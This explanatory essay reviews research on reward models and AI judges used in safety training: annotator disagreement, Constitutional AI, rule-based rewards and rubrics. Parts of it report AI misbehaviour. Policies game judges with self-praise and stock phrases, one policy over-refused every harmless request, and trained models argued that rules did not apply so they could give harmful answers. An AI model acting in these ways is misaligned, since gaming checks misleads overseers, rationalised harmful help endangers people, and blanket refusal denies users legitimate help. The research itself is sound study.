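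A high rank on RewardBench, the standard benchmark for reward models, did not predict whether a model would avoid gender stereotypes. Across 24 models, benchmark score correlated with avoiding racial stereotypes (0.56) and religious ones (0.52), but its correlation with avoiding gender stereotypes was −0.37. The negative correlation is not statistically significant, and it disappears when the analysis leaves out policies that were never trained as separate reward models, so the safer conclusion is that the benchmark is not useful for predicting gender bias. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that a reward model's base model predicted stereotype avoidance better than its benchmark rank did, which fits Christian and colleagues' result.

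Avoiding stereotypes is not always an improvement. The model InternLM2-7B preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, although this preference reversed when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation of the text.

Reward models do not always favour the dialect of the dominant group. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) had ten reward models score the same answers to problems written in both Standard American English and African American English. Eight of them scored the answers differently depending on the dialect of the problem. On average, scores were higher with the standard version for problems about algorithms, and with the African American version for logic and planning. All the differences were small. They may also have little effect on training, because a policy learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, and in this study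 only the prompt changed.

### The case that disagreement is mostly error

The objection to a single score would be weaker if most disagreement came from carelessness. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, checked the human labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons against eight highly rated reward models. For 7% of the comparisons, none of the eight agreed with the human label, and for another 19% only one to three did. Three or fewer models agreed with 39% of the harmlessness labels, compared with 21% of the helpfulness labels.

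To find out why, three people relabelled 160 of the comparisons and explained their choices. They could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad", options Anthropic's workers did not have. The team used their notes to identify six sources of unreliable labels.

| Source | Whole panel and new annotators rejected the label | New annotators called both answers bad | New annotators disagreed with each other |
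|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| The question is a matter of taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria for a good answer | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Same criteria, different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both answers harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both answers wrong or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Some of the labels are mistakes. One user asked for ideas for a date other than board games, and the original worker chose the answer that suggested board games. Clear mistakes made up 64% of the comparisons that no model supported, but that group is only 7% of the data, so the mistakes found there amount to less than 5% of the whole. The comparisons with weak support probably contain more. Where the new annotators disagreed with each other, clear mistakes accounted for only 2% of cases, and nearly all the rest came from differences in taste, criteria and thresholds.

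The panel is also a questionable way to judge labels, since reward models that share a bias will all reject a sound human label that goes against it. After Yeh and colleagues cleaned the data, a policy trained on the result won or tied 77% of the time against one trained on the original. However, GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and it may share the panel's preferences.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give evidence for the opposite reading in *Diverging Preferences*. They examined two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair of answers, and found clear disagreement about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in the first and 24% in the second. They then read a sample of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair. Length was the most common, at 38% in the first dataset and 44% in the second. Errors in the answers played a part in only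 14% and 24%.

In the first dataset, only 5% of disputes were about whether to refuse, while 20% were about which of two refusals was better. Developers who teach a model to refuse politely and usefully are therefore training it on a question annotators disagree about.

When researchers read a disputed pair of responses, they can nearly always find something that people might differ about, but that does not prove the annotators differed about it. Some annotators may have had no settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak preferences that the wording of the task can shape, and some reflect no preference at all.

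A small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) indicates how much people's own inconsistency could contribute to disagreement between annotators. Ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Ignoring ties, that is the rate expected if each person gave their usual answer 80% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. Two people with identical values and that level of reliability would also agree only 68% of the time. Among four such people, at least one would dissent on 59% of pairs, well above the 39% that Zhang and colleagues found with four annotators per pair.

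The figures are not strictly comparable. The repeat test covered only 75 comparisons on an unusual task, deciding how chatbots should use what they remember about a user. It also included slight preferences, which were less consistent than strong ones. Still, the calculation shows that counting disagreements cannot settle whether people differ in their values. Researchers need to ask the same people again. If people who disagreed about whether an answer was harmful repeat their original judgments, the difference between them is real.

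### Clear harms and borderline ones

Error better explains disagreement when the harm is clear. If 97 of 100 annotators say that instructions for making a nerve agent are worse than a refusal, the other three probably clicked the wrong button or misread the text. Pooling the labels corrects for this, and Lin and Brown's theorem applies because nearly everyone shares the rule. Even if the three meant their answers, few people would want a chatbot to give their view any weight, since the harm would fall on others.

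Borderline requests are different because people can agree that an answer about self-harm statistics carries some risk and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. The raters in *PLURIHARMS* disagreed most in the middle-to-high range, and Yeh and colleagues' annotators disagreed most about where to set the threshold. With more labels, we can measure the split more precisely, but we won't remove it. Some of these disagreements are surely noise too, because people are probably least consistent on close cases.

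The harmlessness comparisons have another problem that neither reading covers. The new annotators often called both answers bad, and a person forced to choose between two bad answers may pick almost at random. Developers can fix this fault in the question by collecting better answers or by letting annotators mark both as bad, as Safe RLHF in effect did with its separate safety labels.

### Predicting the split

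One remedy is to have the reward model predict both the average opinion and how widely opinions vary. Zhang and colleagues trained a model that outputs a mean and a variance for each answer, using every annotator's label instead of the majority's. Suppose 60% of people would score an answer +2 and 40% would score it −2, while everyone would score a second answer +0.3. The averages are 0.4 and 0.3, so an ordinary reward model scores the divisive answer higher. A developer who can see the spread could choose the second answer instead.

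The team measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair that annotators agreed on. Guessing gives 50%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 46% on one of the datasets, so the size of its score gaps was no guide to disagreement. The new model reached 62% and predicted preferences just as accurately, but a developer who relied on it would still miss many disputes. It also learns from labels that don't separate differences in values from inconsistency, so a wide spread could mean either.

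*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to separate annotator mistakes from real disagreement before training. It discards logically inconsistent labels and keeps differences of degree, such as one annotator calling the losing answer "normal" and another calling it "bad". This removes some mistakes, but not careless labels that happen to be consistent. The approach also requires several labels per answer, which most preference data lacks. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* used four public datasets with such labels, the largest containing about 40,000 comparisons.

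### Scores for groups and individuals

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single reward model with a set of them. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, reward models with 60% of the total weight should score A higher. Each reward model represents a consistent point of view and is used to train its own policy. The method does not require identifying the annotators or sorting them into groups beforehand, which is an advantage because demographic traits explain little of their disagreement. The drawback is that the developer must train several policies and decide which users get which.

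Personal scores can predict harm ratings better, as the GPT-4.1 results show, but each person in that test had supplied 100 ratings, far more than most users would. Describing the user to the reward model would be easier than collecting that many ratings. Elle tried this with the survey questions, adding a description of a demographic group to each prompt, and found that most models matched a group's opinions better without the description.

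Reward models also make many errors when users state exactly what they want. *RMGAP* contains 1,097 test items, each with four answers in different styles and prompts that call for one specific style. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation suited to a community workshop for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models scored the right answer higher in 70% of pairs and above all three alternatives 49% of the time. On safety topics, its pairwise accuracy was 73%. The benchmark tests style and leaves out harmful requests and refusals, so moral disagreement may be harder still for reward models to score.

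A further objection to personal safety scores is that a user's tolerance for a response doesn't always justify allowing it. Tolerance is a good reason to allow crude jokes, but not to allow help with poisoning people. Personal scores make most sense where the user bears the risk.

### Stating how to combine judgements

Developers who keep a single score could at least choose openly how to combine people's judgements. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work showing that majority voting can under-represent some demographic groups, and work in social choice theory that treats any method of aggregation as a moral decision. Developers who train on pooled judgements make that decision by default, because pooled training combines the judgements by Borda count.

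Ali and colleagues trained seven language models on the same toxicity ratings, combined in different ways. Keeping every rating, even when annotators disagreed, reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority's rating for each answer. Part of this advantage may come from the amount of data, because there were 5,475 individual ratings but only 1,761 rated answers. The models also learned directly from preferences, so these results are not a direct test of reward models.

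Different rules can favour different replies to the same question. When 60 people rank the full explanation first and 40 rank it last, a vote on first choices selects the full explanation, while the Borda count selects the limited answer. A rule that protects the least satisfied group also selects the limited answer, since it is the only reply that neither group ranks last. If the split becomes 70 to 30, the Borda count switches to the full explanation, but the rule that protects the least satisfied group still selects the limited answer. Some developers might prefer to refuse whenever anyone thinks the model should, a policy that Zhang and colleagues mention. This is the most cautious of these rules, but with enough annotators the model would refuse many harmless requests, because a single careless label is enough to trigger a refusal.

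## The view that a model applying written rules should replace annotators' preferences

When critics of the single score ask whose preferences it should represent, some developers reply that a safety score should not represent annotators' preferences at all. A company that trains a chatbot has usually decided which requests the model should refuse and how, and the annotators' job is to apply those decisions. If a language model applies the rules more consistently than annotators do, and developers can change its instructions in an afternoon, they see little reason to keep using annotators.

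### The case against annotators

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, argue for this view from experience at OpenAI. When instructions leave something open, annotators use their own judgement. In one experiment, some annotators who ranked replies about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Fixing such a problem often means collecting new data or relabelling existing data.

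A second, more serious problem was that the first policy trained on OpenAI's safety comparisons refused every harmless request in the test set, even though the annotators had worked with similar rules for months. The instructions had not specified how many harmless prompts should come with a bad refusal among the answers, and only a third did. Good refusals therefore outnumbered bad ones three to one in the data. Safety comparisons made up just 1% of the reward model's training data, but they were enough to cause this. The team fixed the data by inserting refusals as losing answers. Mu and colleagues argue that a written rule avoids the problem because it penalises an unnecessary refusal whenever the policy produces one.

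Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) add in *Constitutional AI* that written principles are more transparent than annotators' labels, because anyone can read a short list of principles but nobody can work out what tens of thousands of labels teach by reading them. They say developers always choose some principles, even if those principles stay hidden in the labels. Anthropic's own earlier assistant had become evasive because crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

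These are good arguments for clear instructions but weaker ones for AI judges, because the refuse-everything policy came from a gap in OpenAI's data plan rather than from poor judgement by the annotators.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's method replaces human labels for harmlessness but not for helpfulness. It starts with a policy trained only to be helpful, which readily answers harmful requests. The policy answers such a request, criticises its answer using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and then rewrites the answer. In one example, the first answer names an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the rewrite advises against it. The team collected four rewrites for each of 182,831 prompts, most of which were written by a language model, and fine-tuned a new model on those rewrites.

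The new model then writes two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model reads the conversation, one principle and both answers, and picks A or B. One principle is to choose the less harmful answer, which a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The label is the probability the feedback model assigns to each answer. If it gives A 80%, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the reward model scores A 1.4 points higher than B. The team mixed the 182,831 AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained one reward model on them all, and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

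Using probabilities as labels worked much better than recording only the winner. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it judged more accurately but put almost all the probability on one answer, and the policy learned to give extreme responses. The team therefore clamped those probabilities between 40% and 60%, which limited the target score gap in any comparison to about 0.4.

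Crowdworkers found the resulting policies more harmless than policies trained on human harmlessness labels, with little loss of helpfulness. This is direct human evidence, but the comparison was not quite even. The crowdworkers in this test were told to prefer a reply that explained its objection over an evasive one when both were equally harmless, while the people who labelled the data for the rival policies were not. People given the same instruction might have produced equally good labels, so the experiment supports writing the principles down more than having an AI apply them.

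### Rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the definition of harm to the model. OpenAI's method gives the judge model narrower questions and uses it to score answers during reinforcement learning, instead of to produce labels for a reward model.

The rules first assign each request a type of reply: compliance, a brief refusal, or a gentler refusal for a user in distress. A language model acting as grader then estimates the probability that each of a set of statements about the answer, called propositions, is true. For example, one proposition is that the answer contains a short apology, another that it criticises the user, and another that it complies with some part of the request. Combinations of propositions define classes that run from ideal to disallowed. The method multiplies the probabilities of a class's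 propositions, then rescales the results so that the class probabilities add up to one.

Take a request for help with a crime, simplified to three propositions and three classes. The ideal reply refuses, does not judge the user and does not comply. Suppose the grader thinks it 95% likely that a reply refuses, 80% likely that it is judgmental and 5% likely that it complies:

ideal refusal: 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.18

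judgmental refusal: 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.72

disallowed content: 0.05

Rescaled, these become 0.19, 0.76 and 0.05. OpenAI tried hand-picked weights of 1 for an ideal reply, 1/3 for an acceptable reply in a flawed style and −1 for disallowed content. These give a rule score of 0.19 + 0.76/3 − 0.05, or 0.39. The method adds this to the score from a reward model trained on human helpfulness comparisons. The table shows the same calculation for two other replies, with invented helpfulness scores.

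| Reply | Refuses | Judgmental | Complies | Rule score | Helpfulness score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 95% | 5% | 5% | 0.86 | 0.5 | 1.36 |
| Judgmental refusal | 95% | 80% | 5% | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| Full compliance | 5% | 5% | 95% | −0.99 | 2.0 | 1.01 |

The polite refusal wins, but not by much. If the helpfulness score for compliance were 2.5, training would favour helping with the crime. The weights therefore have to suit the scale of the helpfulness scores, and in its main experiments OpenAI fitted them to ranked examples with this loss:

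loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of worse answer − total reward of better answer)

The loss is zero when the better answer scores at least one point higher than the other. In the table, the polite refusal scores 0.35 higher than compliance, so the loss is 0.65 and fitting would raise the weights.

A language model wrote the ranked examples, and fitting took a couple of minutes on a laptop. The only human work was labelling 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions. For the rival policy, annotators rated four answers to each of several thousand prompts.

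Researchers who knew the rules well then judged answers without knowing which policy had written them:

| Safety training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues favour the rules because they give the best combined score, 97.1 against 91.7 for human labels. The score, the harmonic mean of the two percentages, penalises harm only lightly, since even the policy with no safety training gets 95.8, more than human labels. On unsafe prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, OpenAI's automatic check found disallowed content in 4% of answers from the rule-trained policy and 0.2% from the one trained on human labels. A developer who worries mainly about harm could reasonably choose the human labels.

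The two methods can also be combined. In smaller models, adding the rule score to a reward model trained on human safety labels cut refusals of harmless requests by 16 percentage points.

This approach depends on a capable grader. OpenAI's largest grader, comparable in size to GPT-4, judged 94% of propositions correctly. The next largest got 75% right, and the smallest got 44%, which is worse than random guessing.

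### Judges that read the rulebook

Later methods give the judge model the written rules. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, the policy learns to reason about the written safety rules before it answers, and the judge that scores its answers has access to the same text.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) gives a recent example of such a judge. The researchers trained an open OpenAI model on documents about a written constitution, then on example answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 checking each answer against the constitution. The rules ranged from refusing to help cause serious harm to preferring six particular cheeses. By the end, the trained model almost always chose a listed cheese, which it had rarely done before, so written rules can evidently teach behaviour that no annotator would have asked for.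 The rules also included honesty, but on one test the model's rate of lying fell in the first two stages and then returned close to its original level after reinforcement learning.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a checklist of criteria for an answer. An AI judge assesses the answer against each criterion and turns its verdicts into a reward. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), developers use rubrics for tasks that have no automatic check, such as the one a compiler provides for code. Rubrics are attractive partly because people can see which criteria produced the reward. *AutoRule* (2025) uses one of the simplest formulas, adding the share of rules that an answer satisfies to an ordinary reward model's score. An answer that satisfies four out of five rules gains 0.8.

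Rules often don't apply to the answer being judged. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) gives the example of a rule about animal protection and a conversation about cybercrime. A judge forced to say whether the answer follows the rule might give "yes" a meaningless probability of 60%. The paper adds a third option, "irrelevant", and scores the answer as the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". If the judge now gives "irrelevant" 90%, "yes" 6% and "no" 4%, the score is only 0.02, so the rule has little effect.

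Rules also differ in how well they predict what people prefer. For *ENCORE* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues had Llama 3 70B rate answers under ten safety rules, then compared the ratings with human choices. The more widely a rule's ratings were scattered, the less accurately they predicted which answer people preferred. The correlation was −0.84 on Anthropic's comparisons and −0.96 on those from Peking University, though both figures are based on only ten rules. The team therefore gives less weight to rules with scattered ratings. This is sensible if the aim is to predict annotators' choices, but it may conflict with the case for written rules, because a developer may care most about a rule that annotators tend to ignore.

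### How often AI judges agree with people

*SHARD* (2026), by Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, includes a small check of an AI judge, Google's Gemma 4, against paid annotators. For each of 50 sensitive prompts, three annotators saw two answers and chose the better one or called a tie. Gemma 4 matched the majority on 76% of helpfulness comparisons and 82% of harmlessness comparisons. The annotators agreed moderately with one another on helpfulness, with a kappa of 0.48.

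With so few comparisons, each percentage could easily be off by 11 or 12 points, so the check cannot establish that the judge is better at harmlessness. Ties make the harmlessness figure even harder to interpret. In the main experiments, Gemma 4 rated more than 90% of pairs equally harmless, and a judge that answered "tie" every time might have matched people about as often.

AI judges seem to do better on narrower questions. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) studied chatbots that consult documents before answering. When a Claude model checked whether an answer matched a reference answer, it agreed with human annotators on 95% to 96% of 100 examples, with a kappa of at least 0.90. When an AI judge sorted replies into compliance and different kinds of refusal, agreement fell to 85% and kappa to just over 0.7. The annotators were the researchers, who presumably understood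 the categories better than crowdworkers would. Even so, the pattern fits OpenAI's reason for splitting its rules into propositions, which was that language models classify specific features more accurately than they rate whole answers.

Deciding which rule applies can be harder than checking whether a response follows it. Of the prompts that Mu and colleagues' automatic labelling marked as requests the model should fulfil, people labelled 15% as requests it should refuse.

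Some model judges are also stricter than people. For *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge a safety method, then three of them rechecked 152 of its verdicts, half "safe" and half "unsafe". They upheld about 98% of the "safe" verdicts but individually relabelled 7%, 9% and 20% of the "unsafe" ones as safe, an average of 11% or 12%. The spread is as notable as the average because the three were colleagues on the same project.

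A strict judge can exaggerate the benefit of safety training. GPT-4o labeled 83% of the base model's answers unsafe and 9% of the trained model's, an improvement of 73 points when calculated from the unrounded figures. If the error rates from the audit hold for both models, people would label about 73% and 10% unsafe, an improvement of 63 points. The judge's strictness affects the base model's figure far more because it labeled most of that model's answers unsafe. Claude Opus, given the same instructions, labeled 64% and 5% unsafe. All three pairs of figures show a large improvement, but a developer who needs to know how unsafe a model is cannot treat them as interchangeable.

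### How often AI judges agree with each other

Developers often check one AI judge against another, which is quick and cheap. Manoranjan and colleagues found that two other models agreed with Gemma 4 on 95% to 99.7% of harmlessness comparisons, well above its 82% agreement with people. They agreed with it on 74% to 92% of helpfulness comparisons. The human check used a different, much smaller sample, and ties inflate the harmlessness figures. Still, anyone who compared Gemma 4 only with other models would probably have overestimated how well it matched people. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may share the same mistakes.

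Elsewhere, judges disagree considerably. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared three open safety classifiers and found pairwise kappas of 0.66, 0.47 and 0.48. The best-matched pair, Meta's LlamaGuard and the Allen Institute's WildGuard, flagged 14% and 20% of answers. At those rates, a kappa of 0.66 means they agreed on about 90% of all answers, but both flagged only about 56% of the answers that at least one of them flagged. WildGuard's verdicts matched the separate accuracy check (kappa 0.67) as closely as they matched LlamaGuard's verdicts.

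Much of this disagreement comes from what each classifier's makers chose to cover, so two classifiers can disagree even when each applies its own rules correctly. Google's ShieldGemma has four policies, which cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. None of them is about fraud, and ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of answers about fraud, while the other two classifiers flagged about 15%. It flagged 33% of answers about chemical weapons, about twice LlamaGuard's rate.

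### What AI labels cost

AI-made comparisons are much cheaper than human ones. The 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in Constitutional AI would cost about $1,800 to $3,700 at Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of one or two cents per AI-made example. They would cost $18,000 to $128,000 at the 10 to 70 cents that *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives for a human comparison.

Manoranjan and colleagues paid annotators $12 an hour, so if a comparison takes a minute, a majority vote of three costs 60 cents. On helpfulness, a model judge costing a cent or two agreed with that majority about three times in four. Whether the savings justify the disagreement depends mainly on whether the judge's errors are random or all in the same direction.

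Grading with a checklist reduces the savings. OpenAI's rules for brief refusals involve about 15 propositions, and a Llama 2 training run produces up to 204,800 answers, so checking every answer against every proposition would take about 3 million verdicts. One-word verdicts should cost far less than a cent each, but a reward model needs only one pass per answer. This is a practical reason to train a reward model on the AI's labels, as Anthropic did.

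Using a model to apply the rules probably saves the most time when the rules change. A developer can edit the grader's instructions, check them on a few hundred labelled answers and refit the weights the same day. With human annotators, the same change can mean discarding existing labels and waiting for new ones.

### Rules still need interpretation

Written rules do not settle every case, and judges interpret them differently. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three AI models judge whether 5,000 answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Their verdicts varied substantially, and the researchers found that most disagreements came from different readings of the rules rather than carelessness.

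In one case, a user asked for a home-school curriculum that fitted certain religious views. The answer listed many scientific topics but left out evolution and climate change, as requested. OpenAI's o3 found no violation because the answer introduced no scientific falsehoods. One could equally argue that a science curriculum without evolution is misleading. In another case, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted an answer on a financial subject because it gave only educational examples, while o3 faulted it for lacking an explicit disclaimer about financial advice. More consistent judging cannot resolve such cases, because someone has to decide what the rule means.

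Judges also differ in how strictly they apply the same rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested models against the published rules of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most lenient of its three judges and GPT-4.1 the strictest. Both scored their own answers slightly higher under their own company's rules. The differences were mostly small, but they give developers some reason for concern about using their own models as judges.

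Developers who choose rules instead of annotators must still decide whose views count. Anthropic's researchers picked their 16 principles in what they call a fairly ad hoc way and hoped that a larger group would revise them. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already agreed on a policy. Users who disagree about borderline requests will also disagree about the rules for them. Written rules let outsiders see which side the developer took, but vague or conflicting principles leave wide discretion to whoever applies them, as Buyl and colleagues found in work that *Mind the Gap* (2026) summarises.

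The policy can also learn to interpret its rules in ways that excuse breaking them. Khursheed and colleagues taught their models the constitution, then deliberately rewarded them for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The models learned to answer these requests, and they reasoned first that the rules did not apply in 92% of their harmful answers, in one case because a shiv is "just a small weapon". Models given the same training without the constitution reasoned this way before 34% of their harmful answers. The test was artificial, but a judge that gave weight to such arguments could fail to apply its own rules.

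### Gaming the judge

An AI judge can be overoptimized in the same way as a reward model. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, noise and a bias towards long answers, flattery and claims that the answer is good. Training can increase the part of the score that comes from bias.

Early evidence fits this account. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work by He and colleagues in which policies added long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. Anthropic saw a version of this problem in 2022, when policies trained for too long under Constitutional AI became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one such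 policy said no and then told the user they were valued.

*AutoRule* argues that yes-or-no verdicts are harder to game than a continuous score because each one is a simpler judgement. This may be true of single criteria, but the evidence in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concerns the total score. After a model was trained on rubric rewards, a judge that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's answers. The researchers ruled out several simple explanations. Shortening the answers by 42% did not make them more appropriate, and a judge from another model family ranked the models the same way. A model fine-tuned on the same data without reinforcement learning did better than the untrained one, so the data was not at fault. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model restored quality only once the policy had stopped learning. The researchers conclude that the failure lies in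 adding up the criteria, since an answer can satisfy every item on a list and still be a poor reply.

Having a language model write the rubric adds another weakness. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes two cases in which a rubric that a model wrote directly from the user's request gave full marks to a poor answer. Developers can add criteria to block a trick once they notice it, as He and colleagues proposed. But a fixed rubric goes out of date as the policy changes, much as human comparisons do, so someone has to keep reading the policy's answers and revising the rubric.

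## Do reward models agree with people as often as people agree with each other?

Defenders and critics of reward models first disagree about how well a reward model's score predicts which answer a person would choose. Two annotators who judge the same pair of answers often agree only about 70% of the time. If a reward model matches human choices at that rate, defenders can say it is as good as another annotator, and critics can reply that one annotator is a low standard. Deciding between them requires knowing how often people agree with each other and how often the reward model agrees with them on the same pairs, but few developers have published both figures.

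### Two people judging the same answers

OpenAI researchers published the oldest figures. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) paid labelers to choose the best of four texts written by GPT-2, an early language model. The labelers chose the most cheerful continuation of a book passage in one task and the best summary of a Reddit post in another. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had labelers choose between two summaries, and later projects have mostly used pairs too. In 2022 OpenAI extended the method to general requests with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

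The table shows these results alongside Anthropic's from 2022 and those of Dai and colleagues from 2023. All of them are now dated, because the models that wrote the answers were far weaker than those of 2026.

| Project | What people chose | Who agreed with whom | Agreement between people | Reward model's agreement with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Most cheerful of four texts (chance is 25%) | Two labelers | 38% | – |
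| | | Two researchers | 62% | – |
| | Best of four summaries (chance is 25%) | Two labelers | 46% | – |
| | | Two researchers | 61% | – |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Better of two summaries | Two labelers | 69% | 71% |
| | | Two researchers | 73% | 78% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Better answer to a request | Two labelers | 72.6% | 69.6% |
| | | Two labelers from a new group | 77.3% | – |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | More helpful or more harmful reply | A researcher and a crowdworker | About 63% | Slightly higher, with researchers |
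| Dai and colleagues, 2023 | More helpful answer | Two crowdworkers | 69.0% | 78.1% |
| | More harmful answer | Two crowdworkers | 66.5% | 74.5% |
| | Better answer overall | Two crowdworkers | 61.7% | – |

The 2019 figures look worst partly because the labelers had four options. With the kappa formula, the researchers' 62% comes to 0.49, equivalent to 75% on pairs. The labelers' 38% and 46% are equivalent to only 59% and 64%. (The paper contradicts itself here. Its main text gives 38% and 46% as the rates at which researchers agreed with labelers, while its appendix gives 44% and 38% for that. The table follows the appendix, which lists every combination.)

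Those labels had a worse problem than low agreement, because the labelers preferred summaries that copied whole sentences from the post, even over summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers just checked for copying, since that is a quick way to make sure a summary is accurate. A reward model could have matched these labelers perfectly and still learned a standard the researchers didn't want.

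Stiennon and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, then managed their labelers much more closely. They trained the labelers on examples that the researchers had already judged, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed those who performed worst. On one set of summaries, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other.

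Anthropic, by contrast, chose crowdworkers by the quality of their writing, let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and never filtered them by agreement. This probably explains part of its low agreement rate. But selection can't explain all of it, because InstructGPT's new labelers, who had not taken the screening test that the original group passed, agreed with each other more often than the original group did.

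### The reward model as one more annotator

The summary experiments give the most direct comparison. On pairs of summaries from the same language model, the larger of two reward models matched a labeler's choice 70.8% of the time, and two labelers matched each other 68.6% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of just under 2 points, so the reward model did about as well as one labeler. When three or more labelers voted, their majority matched another labeler 74.4% of the time, so the reward model probably did less well than a group of three.

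In a harder test of InstructGPT's reward model, OpenAI divided the labelers into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. The model correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by labelers it had learned from and 69.6% of choices by labelers it had not. The human figure to compare these with is 72.6%, the rate at which the same labelers agreed with each other, since the 77.3% comes from a separate group. The reward model was therefore about 3 points worse than a fellow labeler at predicting the choices of people it had not learned from.

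Anthropic compared its researchers, its crowdworkers and a reward model on about 320 pairs. The reward model agreed most often with the crowdworkers, whose choices it was trained to predict. It also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, possibly because training on tens of thousands of choices averages out individual workers' mistakes. But the difference may be due to chance, since an agreement rate of 63% on 320 pairs has a standard error of nearly 3 points. Anthropic's team also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because the reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

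On another Anthropic test, which has designated right answers on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model scored 86% and people averaged 75%. The Electoral College question was one of the model's three most confident mistakes, and the other two were the same kind of mistake.

Reward models tend to become less accurate as the policy improves, and the summary experiments suggest that people have the same difficulty. On summaries from a policy that had already trained against a reward model, the larger reward model matched labelers only 62.3% of the time, while labelers matched each other 60.4% of the time. The second figure has a standard error of 6 points, so this is weak evidence. Still, a fall in accuracy during training does not by itself show that a reward model agrees with people less than they agree with each other.

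A reward model can also agree with people as often as they agree with each other, yet make different mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits to improve existing summaries, then had other labelers and the reward models choose between the original and edited versions.

| Effect of the edit on length | Labelers preferred the edited version | Larger reward model preferred it |
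|---|---|---|
| Longer | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% |
| All edits | 85.6% | 83.7% |

Overall, the reward model was within 2 points of the labelers, but it was 10 points worse at recognising an improvement that made the summary shorter. In another test, it scored a post's title repeated twice higher than the same title given once in 42% of cases, a mistake few people would make. A reward model that agrees with annotators as often as they agree with each other may still not be an equal substitute for them, because its bias toward length does not average out over a training run.

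### Why 73% is not the ceiling

Dai and colleagues' reward models predicted crowdworkers' choices more often than the crowdworkers agreed with each other. Agreement between annotators is therefore not an upper limit for reward models, although developers sometimes treat it as one. Two annotators can disagree because either of them made an error, but a perfect model would disagree with an annotator only when the annotator made one.

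Suppose there is a majority view on every pair, and each annotator independently matches it with probability q. Two annotators agree when both match it or both miss it:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If annotators agree with each other 73% of the time, a reward model that always predicted the majority view would match a randomly chosen annotator 84% of the time. For Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers, the same calculation gives ceilings of 81% for helpfulness and 79% for harmlessness. Their reward models came within 3 and 4 points of those ceilings, respectively.

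The formula holds even if some annotators are more careful than others, because when annotators are paired at random, their agreement depends only on the average q. But it also assumes that errors are equally likely on every comparison, which is false. Stiennon and colleagues describe two summaries of a post by someone anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One wrongly said the poster was unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other was accurate but left out most of the story. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. When labelers are split this evenly, no prediction can match many more than half of their labels.

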